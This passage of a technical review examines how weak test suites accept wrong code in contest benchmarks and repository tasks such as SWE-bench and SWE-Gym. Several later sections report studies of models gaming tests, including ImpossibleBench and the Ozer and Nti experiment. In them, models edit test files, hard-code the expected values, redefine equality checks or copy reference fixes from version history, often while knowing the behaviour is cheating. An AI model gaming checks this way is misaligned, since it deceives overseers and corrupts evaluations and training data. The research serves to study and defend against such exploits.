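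How the researchers sampled the Codeforces programs affects the absolute figures. They submitted to the site 5% of the programs on which the three suites agreed and half of those on which the suites disagreed. They computed precision and recall from the combined outcomes and mention no correction for the different sampling rates. Programs that a weak suite accepted and a stronger one rejected therefore count about ten times too heavily relative to programs on which the suites agreed. Most of these disputed programs were probably wrong, which would make the weaker suites look worse than they are. The problem does not affect the AtCoder half, where the researchers could run every program.

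### Why CodeContests gets both 4% and 89%

AlphaCode's check estimated that 4% of the programs that passed the CodeContests tests were wrong. For the 7B model on the hardest problems, precision was 10.8%, meaning that 89% of the programs that passed nominally the same tests were wrong. Both figures can be right because the two studies measured different things.

| | Li and colleagues | He and colleagues |
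|---|---|---|
| What counts as wrong | Wrong outputs only (4%), or wrong outputs and slow programs (46%) | Wrong outputs and slow programs |
| Who decided | Researchers who read the programs | Official tests and the Codeforces site |
| Models | One with 1 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and 14B, GPT-4o |
| Programs | One accepted program per solved problem, from up to a million samples | Accepted programs from ten samples per problem |
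| Problems | 50 from the validation part, after filtering | 1,253 of all difficulties, in four levels |
| Tests | The original CodeContests tests | The original tests for Codeforces problems, a re-implementation for AtCoder problems |

The treatment of slow programs explains most of the gap. AlphaCode's figure that includes them is 46%. For the 7B model, the average precision of the CodeContests tests over the four difficulty levels is 51.6%, a wrong share of 48%. That the two agree so closely is partly luck, since the models and problems differ, but they are clearly of the same order. (He and colleagues cite the 46% as the share of slow programs alone, but it includes the 4% with wrong outputs.)

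The 89% is also the most extreme figure in the table. It comes from the weakest model on the hardest problems, where few samples are correct. For GPT-4o on level 1, the wrong share with the same tests is 0.5%.

The tests also differed somewhat. CodeContests has very few AtCoder problems, and its program for generating tests was not released. He and colleagues therefore wrote their own version from the published description and used it to generate the tests for more than half of the problems. Their version may be weaker or stronger than the original. The validation and test parts of CodeContests hold only 282 problems, so more than half of the 600 Codeforces problems must come from the training part, which has fewer tests per problem and still includes the weakly tested problems.

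The 4% figure is a poor guide for someone who wants to use CodeContests as a training filter, because it leaves out slow programs and comes from the part of the dataset with the better tests.

### Weaker models and the limit of resampling

Stroebl and colleagues tested whether weaker models produce more false positives than stronger ones. For each model, they used at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem. They calculated the share of programs passing each problem's original tests that also passed the augmented suite, then averaged these shares over the problems. This average rose roughly linearly with the model's single-attempt accuracy, and models from several families lay near the same line.

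This limits resampling, or drawing programs until one passes. Suppose a weak model's accepted programs are correct 80% of the time, averaged over the problems. Unlimited resampling will then yield a correct program for at most 80% of the problems, because it stops at the first program the tests accept. If a stronger model solves 85% on its first attempt, the weak model can't match that rate with any computing budget. Several models were in this position relative to GPT-4o on HumanEval.

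Further attempts can even do harm. Stroebl and colleagues assumed that accepting a wrong program does four times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good. Under that assumption, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in this part of the study, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. The risk of a false positive rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

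A weaker model's lower π alone may explain the link between accuracy and false positives. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models also understand the tasks less well and write more fragile programs, but the correlation does not distinguish between the two explanations. Weakly tested problems account for most of the effect. The original tests had a precision below 90% on 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems, and the relationship was steeper on these problems.

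The EvalPlus scores show no such pattern. Of the accepted programs, 14% of GPT-4's were wrong but only 5% of Vicuna's, although Vicuna is far weaker. The two studies probably differ because they weight the problems differently. In EvalPlus, Vicuna had one attempt per problem and passed only 19, presumably the easiest. Stroebl and colleagues drew hundreds of programs and gave every problem with at least one accepted program the same weight, so hard problems counted as much as easy ones. A self-training run that keeps every accepted program weights the problems roughly as EvalPlus does. Capping the number of programs kept per problem brings the weighting closer to that of Stroebl and colleagues.

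He and colleagues' results also support the link, using different problems and official verdicts instead of an augmented suite. With the TACO and CodeContests tests, precision rises from the 7B to the 14B model and again to GPT-4o at every difficulty level above the easiest. Because they sorted the problems by difficulty, a weak model's success on easy problems cannot hide its errors on hard ones. They tested only three models, two of them from the same family, so their evidence supports the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its exact form. All the models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, and current models would have a much higher π on the same problems.

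Stroebl and colleagues expect false positives to limit training on filtered programs as well, but they did not train a model to find out.

### Correct programs that the added tests reject

An added test can reject a correct program because the test's expected output is wrong or its comparison is too strict. A re-testing study then counts that program as a false positive of the original tests and overestimates the share of programs that are wrong.

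Stroebl and colleagues found 28 problems in MBPP+, the augmented version of MBPP, on which the added tests rejected every program that had passed the original tests, whichever model wrote it. The main cause was that the function for comparing outputs crashed on very large numbers. They left these problems out. The MBPP+ developers had already removed 21 other broken problems, leaving 378. Had the 28 stayed in, every accepted program for 7% of those 378 problems would have counted as wrong because of a fault in the test software.

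The TACO tests have the same weakness on a larger scale, rejecting about a quarter of GPT-4o's correct programs. One AtCoder problem requires the quotient of two numbers to within 0.001. A model's program printed the right answer to ten decimal places, but the TACO tests rejected it because the text did not exactly match the stored answer. He and colleagues found that about a quarter of the problems in their dataset need a special judging function because more than one output is acceptable. HardTestGen uses GPT-4o to write these functions, which helps explain its higher recall. Even so, the HardTestGen tests rejected a quarter of the 7B model's correct programs at level 3.

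In self-training, a recall of 75% raises the ratio of wrong to correct programs in the kept set by a third, compared with perfect recall. The losses are also uneven. If exact comparison rejects most of the correct programs for problems with several valid answers, the model trains on few examples of such problems.

Requiring known correct solutions to agree on each generated test can avoid some of these errors, but it also eliminates some problems. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) started from 12,275 CodeContests problems and re-ran the human solutions on the original tests to check which were correct. A language model then wrote ten input generators per problem. The researchers drew 15 candidate tests from each generator and kept those on which the human solutions agreed.

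When a supposedly correct solution failed a new test, Chambon and colleagues could not always tell why. The test might be invalid, the solution might be mislabeled, or the problem might be unsuitable for automatic testing. They therefore removed tests that caused too many timeouts or crashes, solutions that the results contradicted, and whole problems that had few correct solutions or many false positives. They describe this as giving up recall for cleaner labels. This left 2,723 problems, 22% of the original set. Some of the discarded problems were no doubt bad, but a developer who filters this strictly needs to start with a large supply.

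## Repository patches that pass the project's tests but are wrong

When models train on repository tasks, the filter usually consists of tests written by the project's developers. Developers write these tests to confirm that their own change works and to detect later changes that break it, whereas contest organisers write tests to check thousands of different solutions. Training applies the developers' tests to patches (sets of changes to a project's files) that the developers never saw.

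### How a pull request becomes a task

SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each starts from a GitHub issue, in which someone reports a bug or requests a feature, and the pull request that resolved it. According to the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), SWE-bench includes only merged pull requests that were linked to an issue and changed the tests, and those tests had to fail before the developer's change and pass after it. The model receives the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix, but not the developer's change (the reference fix) or the tests that came with it. Like *Polar*, SWE-bench accepts a patch only if it passes both the fail-to-pass tests, which failed until the reference fix, and the pass-to-pass tests, which passed all along.

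Training collections admit tasks by the same check, which shows only that the reference fix passes the tests and the old code fails them. The false-acceptance rate depends on the wrong patches a model writes when it tries to resolve the issue, and the check includes none of them. A test suite with a false-acceptance rate of 1% and one with a rate of 90% can both pass this check.

One Django task asks for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program. The password has to be a string, and the reference fix converts it to one, but the only test uses a password that is already a string. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports 25 accepted patches that left out the conversion. Running the reference fix could not have revealed the missing test, because the fix passes whether or not a test covers the conversion.

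SWE-bench also leaves out many of the projects' existing tests because it runs only the test files that the pull request changed, as Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* A patch that breaks something covered by another test file can therefore pass.

### Accepted SWE-bench patches under closer inspection

Two other studies re-examined patches that passed SWE-bench's tests. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) read the patches, and in *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran them on new tests written by a language model. Most of the results below are for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human developers screened for clear issues and fair tests, but Aleithan and colleagues' figure is for the full benchmark.

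| Re-test | Accepted patches | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, all of the projects' own tests | 877 from three agents | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, with added tests and a check by hand | The same 877 | About 11% (estimate) |
| Aleithan and colleagues, comparison by hand | 251 from one agent | 31% |
| Yu and colleagues, UTBoost tests | 584 on 26 tasks with weak tests | 16% |
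| Yu and colleagues, UTBoost tests | 11,041 from 30 agents | 1% |
| Yu and colleagues, SWE-ABS tests | The same 11,041 | 20% |

The 7.8% figure is the hardest to dispute. Wang and colleagues ran every test file in the repository, and 68 patches failed a test that the reference fix passed. They ignored tests of coding style and tests with unstable results.

They then looked for errors that no existing test covers. For each patch, they gave GPT-4o-mini the patch and the reference fix, and asked for a test that passes on one and fails on the other. These tests distinguished 260 of the 877 patches from their reference fixes. A difference is not necessarily an error, though, because an issue rarely specifies every detail. Of 77 such patches that they inspected, 22 were wrong and four were correct. They could not judge the other 51 because the issues did not say what the program should do. The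 11% figure counts as wrong only patches like the 22 and those that only the projects' own tests had caught. If all the undecided patches were also wrong, the figure would be about 31%.

In the study by Aleithan and colleagues, three of the researchers read each patch and compared it with the reference fix. They attributed the acceptance of 78 patches to weak tests: 32 were incorrect, 37 were incomplete, and nine changed a different file or function. For another 82 patches, the issue or its comments already contained the solution. Removing both groups lowers the agent's success rate from about 12% to about 4%, which is the study's headline result. But a copied solution can be correct, so only the 78 patches are evidence about the tests.

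Even the 31% may be too high. One of their examples of an incorrect fix concerns Django's ordered set, which stores its elements as dictionary keys. They fault the model's patch for reversing only the keys, whereas the reference fix reverses the whole dictionary. But reversing a dictionary in Python yields its keys in reverse order, so going by this description, the two patches do the same thing.

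For UTBoost, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o choose a place in the project's test files and write new tests there. Two researchers reviewed every case in which a patch and the reference fix gave different results. The 16% applies only to the tasks whose tests this process had shown to be weak. Yu and colleagues also found that the parser SWE-bench uses to read test results from a log misread the names of many tests, for instance when an entry ran over two lines. With a better parser, they found 79 wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified that had passed under the original parser.

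SWE-ABS puts more effort into finding errors by having GPT-5 write new tests from the issue, the reference fix and the existing tests, then add more for relevant lines that no test has run. GPT-5 next writes patches that are wrong but pass the original tests. If the new tests also miss one of these patches, GPT-5 writes a test that rejects it. It also writes correct variants of the reference fix and loosens any test that rejects them.

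These tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, and the top leaderboard agent's success rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The UTBoost tests had rejected only 105 of the same patches, so a re-test that finds few errors is weak evidence that the original tests were good. GPT-5's first tests exposed a wrong patch on 190 tasks. Adding tests for unexecuted lines raised this only to 198, and adding tests aimed at deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251.

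Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that the tests for 53 of them required details specific to the reference fix. They corrected these tests by hand before calculating the 20% figure. Even with those 53 tasks excluded, the new tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15% of the total, so overly strict tests are unlikely to explain most of the result.

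The method also lowered the agents' success rates on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which is harder than SWE-bench Verified but did not have better tests. The rates fell by 16.5 percentage points on average, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

### Wrong patches in a training collection

SWE-Gym is a collection of 2,438 GitHub tasks for training agents, whereas SWE-bench is for evaluation. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym's tests in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* To look for false positives, they used 512 tasks that had passed an earlier check for tests that reject correct patches, leaving out tasks that their model had always solved. That model, the small, open Qwen3.5-9B, made eight attempts at each task and produced 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests, across 432 tasks. The researchers then judged each patch.

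1. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the issue, the relevant code and the patch. They saw neither the tests nor the reference fix.
2. Each model labelled the patch correct, incorrect or uncertain. With an "incorrect" label, it also had to supply scripts that would demonstrate the error.
3. The researchers ran the scripts on the original code, on the reference fix and on the patch.
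4. A patch counted as a false positive only if both models had labelled it incorrect and a script confirmed the error. To confirm it, the script had to give the same output for the original code and the reference fix, and a different output for the patch.

One of these counterexample scripts exposed a patch for the data library pandas that passed every test but ignored one of a function's arguments.

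| Result | Share of accepted patches |
|---|---|
| False positive: both models said incorrect, and a counterexample confirmed it | 26.1% |
| Undetermined: both said incorrect, but no counterexample confirmed it | 9.3% |
| Undetermined: the models disagreed, or at least one was uncertain | 28.0% |
| Both models said correct | 36.6% |

The models' labels often differed. Claude labeled 705 patches incorrect and GPT labeled 1,088 incorrect. They agreed on 656 of these, and 484 of those had a counterexample. The undetermined patches make up 37.3% of the total, so the true share of wrong patches depends more on them than on the exact count of confirmed errors.

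### Why the counterexample rule misses incomplete fixes

Because the original code and the reference fix must agree, the count includes only regressions, meaning behaviour that was right before and that the patch broke. For example, suppose a function for computing averages crashes on an empty list and on a list with a missing value. The issue asks that it return `None` for the empty list and skip missing values, but the hidden tests cover only the empty list.

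| Input | Original code | Reference fix | Incomplete patch | Patch with a regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[]` | Crash | `None` | `None` | `None` |
| `[4, None]` | Crash | 4 | Crash | 4 |
| `[0, 4]` | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Both patches pass the tests, but both are wrong. The last patch skips zeros as well as missing values, and the input `[0, 4]` is a valid counterexample because the original code and the reference fix both return 2. The incomplete patch fails only on `[4, None]`, which can't serve as a counterexample because the original code and the reference fix differ on it, as they must on anything the issue asked to change. The rule therefore can't be used to reject a fix that is wrong only where it still behaves like the old code.

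The restriction avoids some disputes, because a patch that behaves differently where the original code and the reference fix agree has probably broken something. Where the issue asked for a change, the reference fix may be only one of several acceptable answers, which is why Wang and colleagues could not decide on 51 of their 77 patches. But the restriction also leaves out many errors. Of the 22 patches they judged wrong, 11 were regressions and six were partial fixes.

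Zhang and colleagues call their rule conservative, but a human check suggests that it labels some correct patches as wrong. Two of the researchers judged 15 of the confirmed false positives without seeing the models' verdicts. One found 10 to be incorrect and the other found 12. If the same proportions held for all 484, the confirmed errors would fall from 26% of accepted patches to between 17% and 21%. Fifteen patches are too few to establish the true rate. The models may also miss some errors, since each researcher found an error in one of 15 patches that the models had labelled correct.

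### False positives at every level of difficulty

Zhang and colleagues measured each task's difficulty by how many of the model's eight attempts passed. False positives made up 19% to 36% of accepted patches at every difficulty level, and 224 of the 432 tasks with an accepted patch had at least one false positive.

The tests were probably not equally strong across tasks, which would explain why this looks at odds with the formula for the wrong share. The formula predicts far more errors on hard tasks when tests are equally strong throughout. If correct patches always pass and all the undetermined patches are correct, a wrong share of 19–36% implies a false-acceptance rate of roughly 3–5% on tasks where one attempt in eight passed and roughly 57–72% where seven in eight passed.

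The number of passes therefore depends on how lenient the tests are as well as how easy the task is. Some tasks look easy because their tests accept most wrong patches. The difficulty levels that He and colleagues used for contest problems avoid this problem because they did not depend on how often a model passed. A developer who filters SWE-Gym patches cannot assume that a high pass rate means the accepted patches are right.

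### Tests that reject correct patches

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the opposite error, in which tests reject a correct patch. Claude and GPT rated every assertion (a single check within a test) in the fail-to-pass tests of 2,001 tasks. When either model flagged an assertion that might reject a correct patch, an agent wrote a patch that did what the issue asked but differed from the reference fix in the detail the assertion checked. On 1,091 tasks (55%), the tests rejected such a patch and at least one of the models judged it a reasonable reading of the issue. Two of the researchers separately reviewed 45 of the suspect assertions, and for 33 of them both concluded that neither the issue nor the repository settled what the test checked.

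About half of the verdicts involved behaviour not requested in the issue. Others involved an exact string, an unspecified interface or an arbitrary design choice. In one task from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, the issue specifies a particular error when a user removes a permission that does not exist. The test also requires the exact wording of the error message, which the issue doesn't give. Qwen3.5-9B failed all eight attempts. After the researchers added the wording to the issue, it passed seven of eight.

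A single test suite can both accept wrong patches and reject correct ones, because the two errors concern different parts of a program's behaviour. For example, it may require one exact wording of an error message but never run the function next to it. The tests in SWE-bench Verified accept many wrong patches. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI also found that most of the tasks models often fail have tests that may reject valid solutions.

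The 55% and the 26% come from different sets of SWE-Gym tasks, because the researchers counted false positives only after removing or repairing tasks whose tests were too strict. The share of passing patches that are wrong could be higher or lower on the other tasks. If an exact wording requirement rejects correct and wrong patches at the same rate, α and β fall by the same proportion, so that share stays the same and the task yields fewer training examples. Most of this loss is on tasks that look hard. In a sample of 512 original tasks, 74% of those the model never solved had a test that rejects correct patches and that the researchers could not repair, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved.

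### What the audit implies for fine-tuned models

Developers fine-tune agents on trajectories, which record each command and edit leading up to the final patch. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) introduced the collection, used its tests to identify successful trajectories, and trained agents on up to 491 of them. If 26% of the final patches were wrong, about 130 of those trajectories would end in a wrong patch. Some probably did, because the audit found that the tests accept wrong patches on about half of the tasks with an accepted patch. The number can't be estimated from the audit, which examined none of the 491 trajectories, only patches from a 2026 model on a selected set of tasks.

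The audit also didn't measure how such examples affect a model trained on them. A trajectory with a wrong final patch may still contain useful steps, such as finding the right file or reproducing the bug, and the model trains on those too. Zhang and colleagues trained models on the audited tasks, but they used reinforcement learning rather than fine-tuning on accepted trajectories.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, provides more direct evidence about fine-tuning data. The paper examined SWE-smith trajectories that developers had used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B. SWE-smith's builders plant bugs in working code, so the reference fix is the code before the bug. For each task, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a script that ran the changed code on six to twelve inputs. Of 873 accepted patches that were not identical to the reference fix, 61% behaved differently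 from it on at least one input, and 19.4% did so on an input that the issue described.

Claude then reviewed that 19.4% and judged about a third of them to be wrong fixes, or 6.9% of the 873. Most of the rest differed in harmless ways, such as formatting. A second Claude model agreed on most of the wrong fixes and added others, which gives a range of 6.4% to 10.5% for the share of wrong fixes.

Rajan applied the same method to the data used in *R2E-Gym* (2025), which fine-tuned models on 3,321 successful trajectories by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the 485 patches tested, 5.4% were wrong fixes. No person checked any of these verdicts, and models from one family wrote the scripts and did all the reviewing.

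These shares are well below SWE-Gym's 26%, but they cover different errors. The SWE-Gym audit counted only regressions. Rajan reviewed only patches that went wrong on inputs the issue described, which can reveal an incomplete fix but misses most regressions elsewhere. In the SWE-smith data, another 361 patches differed from the reference fix only on inputs the issue did not describe. Rajan did not review these, so the 6.9% excludes any regressions among them.

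## What the accepted wrong programs look like

A program that fails an augmented suite may have missed one corner case, or it may only return stored answers. The re-testing studies mostly counted such programs without sorting them, so the share of wrong programs doesn't show how common each kind is. The limited evidence on the mix comes from individual examples, a few hand checks, and experiments designed to get models to exploit the tests.

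### Mistakes that the tests happened to miss

One HumanEval task asks for the sorted, unique elements that two lists have in common. Liu and colleagues, who built HumanEval+, show a ChatGPT answer that found the common elements, sorted them, and then removed duplicates by converting the list to a Python set and back, which can undo the sorting. Python places each integer in a small set by its remainder on division by eight, so 2, 3 and 4 come out in order, but 1, 6 and 8 come out as 8, 1, 6. The lists in the original tests all happened to come out sorted, and a test added in HumanEval+ exposed the fault. The program attempts the general problem without referring to any test, and its mistake is a careless last line.

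Other accepted programs give correct answers but run too slowly. In the HardTestGen study, such programs made up 30% of the models' wrong programs, about twice the share among wrong programs written by humans, but that figure counts programs that the tests caught. In the hand check of AlphaCode's output, slow programs made up about 30% of the accepted wrong programs with the original CodeContests tests and about 91% with the added tests. The mix therefore depends on the filter as well as the model, and a stronger test suite can leave a training set with fewer wrong programs, most of them slow rather than incorrect.

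In repository tasks, a patch often breaks something next to the code it was meant to fix. The pandas patch in the SWE-Gym audit by Zhang and colleagues ignored an argument called `into`, which lets a caller choose the type of dictionary returned. The argument must have worked before the patch, because the audit counted only regressions. Five of the six distinct patches that passed this task's tests were false positives. The tests never used the argument, but the model could not have detected this because it could not read them.

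The reviews of SWE-bench patches likewise found mainly regressions and incomplete or incorrect fixes, although "incorrect" could include a few hard-coded patches. Austin and colleagues saw hard-coding only very occasionally, even when the prompt included all three tests. Most of the accepted wrong programs in these studies were probably failed attempts at the real task, but none of the studies provides a basis for estimating the percentage.

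### Hard-coding requires knowledge of the tests

A program that returns a stored answer has to contain both the test's input and the expected output, and the easiest place for the model to find them is the prompt. Van der Vleuten found that the worked examples in APPS problem statements are sometimes the hidden tests themselves. For such a problem, a program that stores the printed answers passes the filter and enters the training data.

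When van der Vleuten gave models full access to the examples during self-training, the models overfitted to them, as their programs for the validation problems showed. The thesis gives no count of these programs, and the model was small even for 2023, with 770 million parameters. But the observation led van der Vleuten to keep the examples out of self-training. The examples, which a script had extracted, were also unreliable. The first reference solution passed them for only 61% of the problems, compared with 93% for the hidden tests.

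A model can also guess what a hidden test requires. One SWE-Gym task asks for a warning when a user passes literal JSON text to a pandas function. The issue doesn't give the wording, but the hidden test requires the exact text that the pandas developers used. Zhang and colleagues found that their 9B model passed in two of eight attempts. It may have remembered the real pandas code or imitated similar warnings elsewhere in the repository. Those two patches could well be correct, but a model that can reproduce hidden wording could presumably reproduce a remembered test answer too. Guessing is easiest when there are few possible answers, and a model can write a program that always prints "YES" without knowing anything about the tests.

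### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how readily models exploit tests that they can see. It used 103 hard LiveCodeBench problems and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with tests that Claude Sonnet 4 had altered to contradict the task. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong, so if the task implies that f(2) is 4, a test might require 5. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both 4 and 5. A program that follows the task fails either version, so any pass counts as exploitation.

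The models could read and edit the tests, and they received feedback after each failed submission. Their instructions forbade editing the tests and told them to stop and report any flawed test. GPT-5 still passed 54% of the conflicting repository tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and OpenAI's o3 49%. On the one-off version, GPT-5 passed 76% of the repository tasks but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems.

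When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, pass rates on the impossible repository tasks fell to nearly zero. Most of the remaining passes seemed to come from programs that the models had written broadly enough to handle unexpected tests, so these were probably not hard-coded. This is the clearest evidence that exploitation depends on seeing the tests. However, the models also solved fewer of the original tasks when the tests were hidden.

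The exploits took four forms:

- The model edited the tests.
- It wrote special cases for the test inputs.
- It redefined comparison so that its result counted as equal to whatever the test expected.
- It recorded earlier calls, so that the same input could give a different result the second time.

On the conflicting repository tasks, more than 79% of the exploits by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder were edits to the tests. The OpenAI models used all four methods on those tasks and mostly wrote special cases on the one-off version. A training filter that restores the original tests before grading would reject a patch that passes only because the model edited the tests, so the overall rates overstate how many exploits would reach a training set, especially for the Claude models.

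Some of the repository tasks may also be impossible because the benchmark's alteration broke the test file. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used these tasks in a later study, *It's Just a Small Weapon*, and left out 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones for this reason. Zhong and colleagues had checked only that the altered tests failed on both the reference fix and the unchanged code, and a broken file would pass that check. A model that repaired such a file would have counted as cheating.

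These rates are hard to apply to self-training, mainly because an honest attempt cannot pass an impossible task but can usually pass a weak test suite. A model facing ordinary weak tests therefore has much less to gain from special-casing. Still, when Zhong and colleagues had a language model look for cheating in attempts at the original, solvable tasks, most of the flagged attempts they read were real exploits, including special-casing. Training collections also contain many tasks whose tests reject correct programs. A model that can see those tests is in nearly the same position as in ImpossibleBench.

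### Newer models on contradictory tests

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, ran a similar but smaller experiment with 2026 models. They wrote 20 short Python tasks with five visible tests each, one of which contradicted the specification. They instructed the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also stated that a task was accepted when all tests passed. Each model tried each task six times, under different combinations of pressure and a warning that a person would review its changes.

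| Model | Runs with an exploit, of 120 | Edited the tests | Changed the program to pass the bad test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 9 | 69 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 18 | 65 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 0 | 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 0 | 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 120 |

The last column combines special-cased programs with programs whose general behaviour is wrong. In a binary search task, Gemini special-cased the bad test by adding a line that returned the expected value for the exact list and target in that test, and kept a correct algorithm for every other input. In the counting exercise FizzBuzz, GPT-5.6 changed the program's general behaviour by dropping a rule that the specification required. So even where every passing program breaks the specification, passing doesn't show whether a program is special-cased.

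Few of these programs resulted from misunderstandings. Two judge models read the reasoning behind the 467 exploits. In 97% of cases, both found that the model had recognised the conflict between the test and the specification. In 34%, both found that it had called its own approach a hack, hard-coding or cheating.

When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority and that the model should leave a contradictory test failing, none of the seven models exploited the tests in 280 runs. Wording had a similar effect on the short problems in ImpossibleBench, where the strictest prompt cut GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting version from 92% to 1%. Strict wording helped far less on the repository tasks, where GPT-5 passed 54%, compared with 66% with a looser prompt. Giving the model an option to stop and ask for human help lowered its pass rate on those tasks to 9%.

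A self-training prompt that shows the tests and asks for a program that passes them is closer to the permissive conditions. The exact percentages come from 20 tasks and may not carry over to other problems, but they range from 0% to 100%, so a developer can't assume a typical rate for current models.

### The precedent in automated program repair

Researchers found wrong patches that pass weak tests long before language models wrote code. An automated repair tool takes a faulty program and a test suite, tries many edits, and keeps one that makes all the tests pass. This is the same kind of selection as in rejection sampling, but the tool has no description of what the program should do. Suppose a program crashes while checking a user's permissions. Deleting the check stops the crash, and the edit passes unless a test checks that users without permission are refused.

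Such deletions turned out to be common. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examines the patches reported for GenProg, an early and influential repair tool, and for two related systems. The great majority were wrong and amounted to deleting functionality.

Repair researchers call a patch "overfitting" if it passes the tests without correctly fixing the fault. Ye, Gu and colleagues assembled a large labelled set of these patches for Java in *Automated Classification of Overfitting Patches with Statically Extracted Code Features* (2019). They started with 62,824 patches from repair tools and discarded 37,777 duplicates and 9,190 that did not pass the original tests, leaving 15,857. Automatically generated tests then exposed 8,299 of these (52%) as overfitting. The researchers added 2,003 human-written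 patches as examples of correct ones, so the proportions in the final set of 10,302 don't measure how often patches that pass the tests are wrong.

The label "overfitting" here means that the patch failed a generated test. It covers deletions, incomplete fixes and any special cases, because nobody read the 8,299 patches to sort them.

A language model works from a written description and seldom edits at random, so it may delete functionality much less often than GenProg did. GenProg is still a useful precedent because it helps distinguish stored answers from deletions. Storing an answer requires knowledge of the test, but a tool that tries enough edits can find a passing deletion without that knowledge. Hiding the tests during self-training therefore protects against stored answers but does little to prevent deletions.

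### What would show that a program is hard-coded

A program that fails an augmented test suite is wrong, provided the added test it fails is correct. The failure is only weak evidence of hard-coding, because partial solutions fail in the same way and appear to be more common. Three more inputs for the `remove_Occ` task from the first section, which removes the first and last occurrence of a character, illustrate what a single pass-or-fail result leaves out.

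| Program | `("banana", "n")` | `("level", "l")` | `("banana", "a")` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | `"baaa"` | `"eve"` | `"bnan"` |
| Partial | `"baaa"` (right) | `"eve"` (right) | `"bnn"` (wrong) |
| Special-cased | `"anan"` (wrong) | `"eve"` (right) | `"anan"` (wrong) |
| Hard-coded | `None` (wrong) | `None` (wrong) | `None` (wrong) |

A suite with these three inputs rejects all three wrong programs and records the same failure for each, so the results on individual inputs are more informative. The partial program is right on two of the inputs, while the hard-coded one passes only the original tests. A program that passes its tests but fails on nearly every similar input almost certainly contains hard-coded answers.

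Testing on fresh inputs can also miss hard-coding. The MBPP program that returns true only for the Woodall number 383 gives the correct answer for almost any number chosen at random, because Woodall numbers are rare. Gemini's binary search gives the correct answer for every input except the one in the contradictory test.

Reading the code would catch both, since it contains the test's values. A simple script could also search accepted programs for the inputs and outputs of the visible tests. But a branch for a particular input is not proof of exploitation. In one SWE-Gym task, the issue describes a fault with arrays that have no dimensions, and a patch that handles only such arrays fails a hidden test on a plain integer. Zhang and colleagues had two families of models, Claude and GPT, judge whether the test was fair. One judged that the issue concerned only arrays, and the other that it described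 a more general cause. Whether the patch is a complete or partial fix therefore depends on how the issue is read.

Judge models can read far more programs than people can, but they miss many exploits in complex code. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 review known exploits. The judges caught 86% to 89% on LiveCodeBench problems. On repository tasks, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 57% to 65%. In one case, the task was to stop Django from using two outdated option names for MySQL, but the altered test required the old name to take precedence. The model wrote a patch that passed the altered test and described the change as "backward compatibility", and Opus 4 accepted the explanation.

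*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for a "violation". It requires evidence that the agent took a specific way around the task, that it did so knowingly (unless the act is deceptive in itself), and that doing so affected the grade or was meant to. If any of these is missing, an undeserved pass counts only as "unearned", which includes wrong or incomplete work that the tests accepted. Two of the researchers separately labelled 39 attempts as legitimate, unearned or a violation and agreed on 31, so people find the distinction difficult too.

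On SWE-bench Pro, violations affected 73% of the tasks that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed and 11% of those that its successor Fable 5.1 passed. The figures for OpenAI's models were 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Luo and colleagues did not give all the models the same access to the network and to the repositories' histories, so the drop may not be entirely due to the models. Many of the violations consisted of finding the reference solution in the project's version history, and a copied solution can be correct, so these figures are not rates of hard-coding.

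Convincing evidence that a single program is hard-coded would therefore include both values from a visible test in its code and wrong behaviour when a tester changes those values slightly. A developer who only wants to estimate how common hard-coding is could sample programs for the same problems with and without the tests in the prompt, then re-check the accepted ones on an augmented suite. If more of the accepted programs were wrong when the tests were visible, as a share of the total, that would suggest some were written to fit the tests. The comparison would probably underestimate the effect, because seeing the tests also helps a model understand the task and avoid some ordinary mistakes.

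## Fine-tuning experiments with weaker and stronger test filters

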